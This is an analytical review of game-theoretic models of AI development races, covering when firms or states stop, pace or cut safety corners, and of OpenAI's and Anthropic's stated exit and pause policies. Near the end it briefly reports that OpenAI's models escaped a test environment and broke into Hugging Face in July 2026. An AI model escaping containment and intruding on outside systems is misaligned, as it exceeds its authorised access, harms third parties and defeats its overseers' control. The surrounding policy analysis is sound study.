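The total risk can be high even though the thresholds look low, because the thresholds describe only how rational firms behave. One firm that never stops is enough to cause a disaster eventually. If each firm is rational with probability $p = 50$ per cent, at least one firm never stops in 75 per cent of races, so at least that share of races end in disaster. Even at $p = 90$ per cent, the share is at least 19 per cent.

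### Why faster detection can first hurt and then help

When firms or governments monitor each other better, news travels faster, which makes one of the two ways of stopping easier and the other harder.

A firm that stops first benefits from faster detection, because its rival follows sooner. A firm that plans to stop at the same moment as its rival can instead race on for a while to check whether the rival really stopped. Faster detection reduces what the firm loses by checking. If both firms prefer to check, neither stops.

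Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, a probability of about 8.3 per cent.

| Average detection lag | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 5 years | may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| 1 year | always race forever |
| 3 months | race forever with probability at most 56% |
| 1 month | race forever with probability at most 38% |

The bad range is a lag of between nearly seven months and about two years and four months. An inspection scheme that shortened the lag from five years to one would remove the only good equilibrium, and it would have to shorten the lag to seven months to do any good.

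If a firm thinks the probability that its rival is rational is less than about 4.7 per cent, stopping first is not worthwhile, however fast detection is. The middle zone of trust disappears once the average detection lag falls below about 13 months, leaving a single threshold. If detection is immediate but some firms may never stop, Fudenberg and Koh find that rational firms can be sure of avoiding ruin only if one stops first and the other follows. A plan to stop simultaneously fails because either firm could wait an instant to see what the other did.

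So "stop when the rival stops" is an incomplete exit rule for a model. The modeller also has to specify which firm stops first, or how both know the date, and how long each takes to find out.

### When fear of being beaten outweighs the danger

In a different model, danger does much less to restrain a race. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at all cognitive work. The irreversible act is deployment, and the race ends when one side deploys.

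Let $V$ be the value of a safe AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $\pi$ the probability that it is safe, and $D$ the loss that each side suffers if it isn't. If the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI, the two sides receive

$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same for both states, so it cancels out when a state compares $L$ with $F$ to decide whether to deploy before its rival. The state deploys as soon as $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is.

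Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, and a catastrophe would cost each side 200. A state deploys when the prize is worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value for it only when the prize exceeds 62.5. Between those figures lies what Tan calls the suicide region. With a prize of 50, the leader expects to lose 10, but if its rival deployed instead it would expect to lose 40. Raising $D$ to 400 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 and moves the second to 112.5, so greater danger widens the region. (Tan's proof of this gives the change the wrong sign, but the conclusion is correct.)

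The incentive becomes stronger if each side believes it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Deploying first then appears to prevent an expected loss of $0.1 \times 200 = 20$, which is more than the deployment cost. The state would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying. This motive, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is stronger the larger the state believes the catastrophe would be.

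In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous, but in Tan's model the danger does not change what states do. The difference comes mainly from what each model assumes will happen if a competitor holds back. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can cause its rival to stop too. In Tan's comparison, if a state waits, its rival deploys at that same moment, with the same chance of catastrophe.

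That assumption matters a great deal. With a prize of 50, neither side would lose anything if neither deployed. Waiting would also raise the chance of safety, which in Tan's model grows with research time. If both sides doubled their research time, that chance would rise from 80 to 96 per cent, and deployment would then be worth 30 to the leader.

Suppose a state believes that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing will happen. It then deploys when

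$$V > \frac{I + (1-q)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If $q$ is 1, the threshold is 12.5, the same as Tan's. If $q$ is 0, it is 62.5, which is the threshold for a first strike in Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits keeps the peace. If $q$ is 0.9, it is 17.5, and doubling $D$ raises it to 22.5. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the threshold unless the rival is certain to deploy, though only slightly when the rival seems very likely to.

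Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way, so the opponent's acceleration is the default. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. He also points to the growth of American and Chinese AI investment in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of extinction. That evidence doesn't distinguish his model from Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms also race despite a known danger until they reach the ceiling.

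Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone, would not slow the race, because it would raise only the estimate of $D$. But a disaster might also lower people's estimate of $\pi$, the probability that the technology is safe, which would raise the threshold. If $\pi$ fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double from 12.5 to 25. This would stop states whose prize was worth 20, though not those whose prize was worth 50.

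### Changing what the winner and loser receive

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses fail because they do not alter the payoffs, and proposes two changes. His May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a comparison with a planner who counts both sides' losses.

One change is to make the state or firm that deploys liable for a catastrophe. Tan sets the required liability at $2D$, the combined loss of the two sides. In the example, a leader that owed 400 on top of its own loss would deploy only when the prize exceeded 112.5, the same threshold above which deployment is worthwhile for the two sides together.

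Nobody may be left to collect damages after such a disaster. Tan accepts this but argues that the prospect of liability would still deter unsafe deployment, because a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. His argument holds only if the developer gives real weight to survivable failures. Tan also suggests having developers pay money into escrow before deployment, which would avoid the problem, though the sum needed might be more than any developer could raise.

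The other change is to give the follower a share of the prize, $S$, through an agreement such as a windfall clause, under which a developer commits in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. The threshold for deploying first becomes $I/((1-2S)\pi)$, which rises without limit as $S$ approaches one half. In the example, the follower needs a share of about 44 per cent to close the suicide region. At that share, the leader deploys only above 112.5, as it would under full liability. A 20 per cent share raises the threshold only from 12.5 to 20.8.

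Tan is cautious about monitoring because it may destabilise the end of the race, and the reasoning resembles Fudenberg and Koh's. A state that can verify that its rival is years from deployment can wait and improve safety. But if it sees that the rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### What the results owe to their assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops leaves one fewer to persuade, until a single firm remains and prefers to stop. More firms raise the ceiling, however. With five equal firms in the score contest, each has 20 per cent of the market and 80 per cent left to win, so the gain from progress rises from 0.8 to 1.1 a year and the ceiling rises from 3.47 to 4.26 years. The probability that a disaster has happened by then is 89 per cent.

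The assumption that the firms are equal matters more. Both start level and advance at the same speed, so any firm still working is at the frontier. If one firm were behind and the danger depended only on the frontier, that firm could catch up without adding to the danger. It would have no safety reason to stop until it drew level, so a leader that stopped first would have to accept losing its lead.

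The firms in the model also know the hazard and agree about it. Suppose instead that B thinks the technology half as dangerous as A does. If A stopped at 3.47 years, B would carry on to about 4.4, so A's stop would no longer end the danger and the argument for the ceiling would fail. If the firms were unsure of the hazard, they would also learn from surviving. A firm that starts out thinking a hazard of 1 a year and no hazard equally likely will put the chance of danger at only 27 per cent after a year without a disaster. A period without disaster would therefore encourage firms to go on, whether or not the technology was safe, whereas a period without success discouraged them in the previous section.

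In the delayed version, news that a firm has stopped arrives late but is always accurate. A firm can't fake a stop or restart after a real one. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts to future work, noting that restarts would raise the separate problem of sustaining restraint. The paper requires the discount rate to exceed the difference between $a$ and $b$, but its example has a discount rate of 0.1 and a difference of 0.25. The values in the tables above are still finite because the hazard shortens the expected length of every race.

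Each firm loses only its own profits in a disaster. If each instead lost twice the value of those profits, the ceiling would fall to 1.73 years, just as it would if the hazard doubled. A government that counted the public's losses would want both firms to stop even earlier.

Fudenberg and Koh examine two changes to how risk works, both for firms that immediately see when a rival stops. In the first, the hazard is higher when more firms are racing. The ceiling then depends on the hazard a lone racer would create, because the last firm faces that hazard once its rival has stopped. If a lone firm creates the same hazard as before and two firms create twice as much, the ceiling stays at 3.47 years, but the chance of a disaster if both firms race until the ceiling rises from 78 to 95 per cent.

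The second change has a larger effect. Suppose the danger comes from the technology's existence and remains at its highest level after both firms stop. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard. For a firm level with its rival, the ceiling comes where the proportional gain from progress no longer exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda'(t)}{r+\lambda(t)},$$

where $\lambda'(t)$ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. In the score contest this quantity never reaches 0.4, while the gain from progress for level firms is 0.8, so the ceiling disappears. A monopolist would still stop, but after 3.0 years instead of 1.91. In the example with a constant hazard, the quantity is zero. Stopping would then bring no safety at all, and each firm would do better to race on even if it could see its rival stop immediately.

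## Allowing firms to pause and return, and laggards to cut corners

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time, so two firms can slow down together without either leaving the race.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Capability is again measured in years of full-speed work. The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Both firms face a disaster hazard only while the more capable one is above the threshold, and the hazard rises or stays level as that firm moves further above it. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

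Take $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and a discount rate of 0.3. Two level firms on the threshold can race, which raises each one's profit by $\alpha - \beta = 0.25$ a year. Or they can pace, which means advancing at speed $g$ so that they stay exactly on the threshold. Pacing raises profits by only 0.125 a year, but it is safe. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard is at least

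$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) = 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125.$$

When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. For example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.1 for each year's work above the threshold has an effective hazard of 0.16.

A second cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha = 0.25$, comes from the case where a firm exactly on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to speed $g$, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. It gives up only 0.25 a year of growth, because the rival's progress continues either way. When the effective hazard is above 0.25, the leader does better by slowing down even against this rival, so "always race" is no longer an equilibrium.

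| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.7 | racing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.7 | racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 5.7 | pacing |

The values are multiples of current yearly profit. At a hazard of 0.20, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone, because if one slows while the other races, the rival takes the lead and the danger is the same. At 0.10, the firms prefer to race because they discount the future and count only their own lost profits, even though a disaster will eventually happen if they do.

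### What the leader and the laggard do

Under the pacing strategy, level firms below the threshold race up to it. Level firms slightly above it pause until it catches up, but if they are too far above it they race on. In the example, they pause if the wait is no longer than about 15 months with a hazard of 0.2, or about two years with a hazard of 0.3. A pause that would have been worthwhile early in the race may therefore not be worthwhile later.

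A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the frontier. With a hazard of 0.2, a leader on the threshold waits for the laggard if its lead is less than about 2.1 years of work, a gap that takes the laggard 4.2 years to close. If the lead is larger, the leader races forever. If the hazard rises with distance, a leader already above the threshold may also race for a while and then pause. The laggard has a reason to hurry, because waiting is less attractive to the leader if the laggard is slow.

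Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.125 to 0.05 and the other from 0.25 to 0.10, because racing adds less to the firms' growth. Pacing is also easier for more patient firms when the hazard rises with distance. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed.

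Firms can also enforce pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as both always have, and both race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is credible at hazards between 0.125 and 0.25, where racing is the best reply to a rival that races. However, the firms may not prefer the safe arrangement. At a hazard of 0.15 in this example, Fudenberg and Koh show that taking turns to develop is an equilibrium that earns each firm more than pacing does but exposes both to a disaster.

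The safety threshold in this model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need access to the most capable models, a long pause might also slow the threshold's rise, and the firms would have to wait longer than they expected.

### How hidden progress undermines pacing

AI companies build and use models internally before they release them. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival, and starts to produce profits and danger, only when the firm deploys a model after a fixed lag. A firm that races secretly for the length of the lag can build a lead that its rival never closes, even by racing in response. In the example, a one-year lag allows a lead of half a year of work.

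Pacing can then survive only if the lag is short enough:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | under 3 months |
| 0.15 | about 14 months |
| 0.20 | about 4.5 years |
| above 0.25 | any lag |

Racing together remains an equilibrium at every detection lag. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection could make things worse before it made them better, because each firm doubted that its rival would ever stop. Neither firm has that doubt in this model, and a shorter lag never makes things worse. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting in an outside evaluator.

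They assume a model is harmless until a firm deploys it, which is optimistic. If companies' internal use of a model can also cause a disaster, a firm that hides its progress is hiding a danger as well as a lead.

### Whether a laggard's exit makes the race safer

Pacing depends partly on the rival staying in the race. Two firms that slow down together each give up 0.125 a year of growth, because each also benefits from the other's restraint. If the laggard quits for good and its technology stops improving, a leader that slows down gives up the full 0.25. So at a hazard of 0.2, two firms can sustain pacing, but a firm left alone would race past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse permanent exit in this model, but the result follows from their profit formula, in which a firm's progress raises its profit by the same percentage whether or not it has an active rival. In the patent race,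 by contrast, a firm left alone slowed down.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reach the more familiar conclusion that fewer teams usually mean less danger. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

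If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of $n$ teams chooses a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, or full safety if this value is above 1. The table gives the chance of a disaster when a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own.

| What each team knows | $\mu = 1$, 2 teams | $\mu = 1$, 5 teams | $\mu = 5$, 2 teams | $\mu = 5$, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
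| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When $\mu$ is 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible advantage in capability, and extra teams always increase the danger. When $\mu$ is 5, capability matters much more. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a field of five than in a field of two. If three of the five teams left, the danger would therefore rise from 1.3 to 3.0 per cent.

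Which team leaves also matters. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, with $e = 0.5$. The leader's safety level is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, so the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent. That chance stays the same if the weakest team leaves, but if the second team leaves, the leader's lead grows to 0.7 and its safety level rises to 1. A rule that removes the team furthest behind would therefore remove the one whose exit improves safety least.

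*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), studies two competitors and drops two of these assumptions: that the higher score always wins, and that only the winner's precautions count. When luck also affects who wins, the race is often safer if both sides know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Competitors who learn that their capabilities are far apart compete less, though those who learn that they are close cut more corners.

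When the loser's precautions matter more, the race is more dangerous in most of the cases examined. Laggards tend to cut more corners than leaders, and each side leaves some of the safety work to the other. A reckless laggard's exit would then remove a source of danger as well as a competitor, provided it also shut down its systems.

### How corner-cutting spreads

The discouragement effect makes a laggard ease off, but a laggard that can trade safety for speed can cut corners instead. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers who either follow safety precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them moves $s$ times as fast but has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains.

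Suppose first that the winner's prize is much larger than anything the developers earn along the way. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe ones also share it and finish sooner, so their average gain per unit of time is $(1-p)s$ times as large. Mutual safety is therefore better for the developers when

$$p > 1 - \frac1s.$$

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Developers copy whoever is doing better, and in the long run copying favours safety only if a developer that meets each type equally often earns more by being safe. That requires

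$$\tfrac12 > (1-p)\left(s + \tfrac{s}{2}\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk of a setback is between them, developers would be better off if they all took precautions, but unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in that range. Below 33 per cent, they count unsafe development as the better outcome, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone else.

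The range in which safety loses out grows with the number of developers, because a larger group is more likely to include one that skips precautions and wins. This agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues usually find when they add teams, although Han and colleagues' developers cannot leave the race.

If the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more than finishing first, and safe development usually spreads without help. Developers may then be more cautious than is good for them, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking when the risk of a setback is low. A modeller who misjudges the length of the race could therefore recommend the opposite of the right policy.

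In that model every developer competes with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks, where developers compete only with those they are connected to. A regular grid made almost no difference to the amount of unsafe development, but networks in which a few developers had many connections and most had few greatly reduced it, in both short and long races. They infer that regulators could concentrate on a few well-connected developers and influence the rest through them.

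### What people did when they fell behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants played in pairs as rival companies. A safe move advanced a player one step, and an unsafe move advanced them one and a half. The unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split it. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so races averaged nine rounds.

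The experimenters varied the risk that a winner who had always made unsafe moves would suffer a setback. The table shows the average earnings, calculated from the rules, of players who always make the same kind of move.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

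With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, a player does better to make the same choice, safe or unsafe, that it expects from its rival.

Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Before collecting any data, the experimenters had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the two risk levels was only 0.03 standard deviations. The experimenters added the 10 per cent version later, and players in it were unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the statistics agree with this one.)

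The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, the player's odds of choosing unsafe (the probability of an unsafe choice divided by the probability of a safe one) more than doubled.

The effect of falling behind depends on what both players had just done, so the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests. The table uses the estimates from the most complete analysis.

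| Previous round | Effect of being one step further behind on the odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both safe | up 34% |
| Only the rival unsafe | up 8% |
| Only the player unsafe | down 16% |
| Both unsafe | down 19% |

Players who had just been safe were more likely to turn unsafe if they were behind, while those who had just been unsafe were, if anything, less likely to stay unsafe if they were behind. The 34 per cent figure is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and is not significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices ($p = 0.113$).

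The experimenters acknowledge that they looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. They also caution against interpreting the estimates as causal effects, since a player's earlier choices affect both their position and what they do next. Their model, in which players copy successful strategies, reproduced the broad differences between risk levels, but it fitted best when players responded only weakly to their earnings.

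The design's main limit for modelling exit is that players could not leave or pause, so a player who might have quit had to choose between the safe and unsafe options. The setback also did not affect losers. In a race where a disaster harms everyone, a laggard has more to lose by cutting corners.

### Pausing from behind

Some people concerned about AI risk have argued that a laggard with no chance of winning has a reason to stop, because a disaster would harm it too. It would rather lose to a careful leader than to a hurried one, so it should pause and prove to the leader that it has paused. The leader, now sure of winning, can then pause too and spend the time on safety.

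Suppose the laggard values winning at 1, the leader's safe victory at 0.3 and a disaster at 0. The chance of a disaster is 20 per cent if the laggard races, because the leader then hurries, and 10 per cent if the laggard pauses. A laggard that can't win expects $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ from racing and $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ from pausing, so it should pause. But if racing gives it even a 6 per cent chance of overtaking the leader, it expects slightly more than 0.27 from racing and should race.

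The argument holds only under several other conditions. The laggard must prefer the leader's victory to a disaster, which a government might not if it expected to live under a hostile power. The laggard must also gain little from having a second-best AI. The leader must be able to verify the laggard's pause and be far enough ahead to resume in time if the laggard starts again. It must also value the reduced risk more than the months it gives up.

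The person who made this case withdrew most of it in May 2026, for two reasons. AI progress might not be smooth enough for the two sides to go through these steps in order, and a short pause seemed nowhere near long enough to make such systems safe. The second reason is especially damaging because, if the leader's pause leaves the risk at 20 per cent, the laggard gets 0.24 whether or not it stops.

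Pausing from behind is nearly the reverse of pacing, in which the laggard races and the leader waits for it. In the pausing argument, the leader wants only to win, so it has no reason to hurry once it is safe from the laggard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even an unchallenged leader has a reason to hurry, because capability brings in profit continuously. AI companies earn money from each new model, so they are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's leader. A state that wants only to be ahead of its rival might be closer to the leader in the pausing argument.

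### The prisoner's dilemma dispute

People who think no side can risk stopping often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this for states racing to build superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. As an example of the view they reject, they cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage.

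A small example shows how much the size of the danger matters. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a state, losing to its rival is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −9 to each side. If neither builds the technology, nothing changes. If both build it, each is equally likely to win. The chance $p$ that the winner's system causes a disaster is the same whether one side builds or both do.

If its rival pauses, a state that builds alone has an expected payoff of $(1-p) - 9p$, which is negative when $p$ is above 10 per cent. Above that threshold, each state does best to pause if the other does, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from a disaster. If a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

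Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium because, as in Tan's model, the risk of disaster cancels out of a state's decision when its rival is certain to build. A state will therefore pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too.

| Chance that the winner causes a disaster | Confidence in the rival's pause needed to make pausing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | impossible (a prisoner's dilemma) |
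| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma thus depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, and on how much each side values winning. Two governments that judge these differently can disagree about which game they are playing. If only one of them thinks the danger is above the threshold, mutual pausing isn't stable, because the other would rather build.

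Roussel and colleagues add a gap in capability between the two states and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes it. Depending on the cost of losing control, they find four situations:

- If that cost is very high, both states pause whatever the other does.
- If it is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
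- In between, there may be two equilibria, as in the example above, and the states need some way to trust each other.
- The leader may also pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake and worries less about losing control.

In the last case, an exit rule that always removes the laggard would mispredict how both states behave. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and, up to a point, when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

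Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing shows another way a prisoner's dilemma can arise. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5.7 to each firm and racing 5.0. Pacing can be an equilibrium if each firm can see the other's progress. If progress stays hidden for more than about 14 months, firms can no longer sustain pacing, although both would still prefer it. Better information about rivals could therefore make restraint possible even if no firm changes its estimate of the danger.

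Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, because concern about losing control of AI is rising. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, but their model depends on how bad each government itself considers losing control to be.

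## Testing the exit rules AI developers have written for themselves

AI companies have written down some of their conditions for stopping, and in 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped parts of their work. In 2024, three smaller companies left the race to train the most capable models without having published any stopping rule.

### OpenAI's promise to join a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a rule for leaving the race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

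In a memoryless patent race, that trigger corresponds to a success rate of about 0.35 a year. If a rival has that rate and OpenAI's own is 0.3, OpenAI would win 46 per cent of the time by staying in, so the clause could require it to leave when it was almost as likely to win as its rival.

OpenAI did not say who would decide when its commitment to assist a competitor applies. Someone would have to estimate the competitor's chances of success from what it had made public, and judge whether it was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. If two companies made the same commitment, each might conclude that it should assist the other.

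Whether OpenAI would want to follow the rule depends on how it values a rival's success. Suppose it values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0.7 and a disaster at 0, and there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster if it steps aside. If it has a 46 per cent chance of winning, it should step aside only if racing on would raise the chance of disaster to 21 per cent or more. If it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, that threshold falls to 9 per cent.

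The case for leaving the race is much stronger on the Charter's own terms. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, so any reduction in danger would justify stepping aside. Investors are unlikely to agree. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the exit clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

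OpenAI left its Charter's promise to step aside out of a new statement of principles in April 2026. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer do so. In *Their principles*, the newsletter writer caput calls the promise the "merge clause" and counts two mentions of AGI in the new document, compared with twelve in the old one. But the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. When OpenAI explained its pauses later that year, it cited its own safety standards, not the clause.

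### How Anthropic's lead became a condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally dealt with the company's own models, largely regardless of its rivals. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, set capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the required security in place, it would pause training any model at least as capable until it could.

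A footnote in Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and at serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0 replaced this system on 24 February 2026. The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

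| When Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What it commits itself to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed until it does |
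| A competitor has one or soon will, without such evidence of safety | No commitment to delay |
| Unclear evidence about competitors | Use its best judgement |

The delay in the first row therefore starts only if Anthropic has a significant lead, and it ends if Anthropic loses that lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, regards anything above three months as significant, and needs eight months to make its model safe. If its rival keeps working at full speed, Anthropic's obligation ends after six months, with the safety work unfinished. The policy gives no figure for a significant lead, so Anthropic decides when its lead is no longer significant.

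Anthropic's rule is the reverse of pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a leader waits for a rival close behind and races on if its lead is very large. The two differ because Anthropic is preparing for a rival that would not cooperate.

Anthropic's stated reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

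Critics saw Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy as a broken promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires" Anthropic to pause training temporarily if scaling outstrips its safety procedures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have read the original as "binding ourselves to the mast", and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers pointed to an earlier description of such commitments that promised delay "if needed". One argued that it would have been odd for this to mean delay only if others were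 delaying too.

The footnote supports Karnofsky's narrow point that the old pause commitment was conditional, but the default has changed. Anthropic was previously committed to pausing unless a rival was reckless. It is now committed to pausing only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Its collective action argument also assumes that rivals would continue whatever Anthropic did, much as Tan's model of two states does.

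GovAI's point about incentives also applies to the new policy, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its definition of a highly capable model, so that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must also approve. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

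### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most capable models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited route for running code fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining work piece by piece. A significant number of tasks were still waiting in mid-August.

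On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI applies that label to, among others, models that can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, so the delay and the pause were both temporary.

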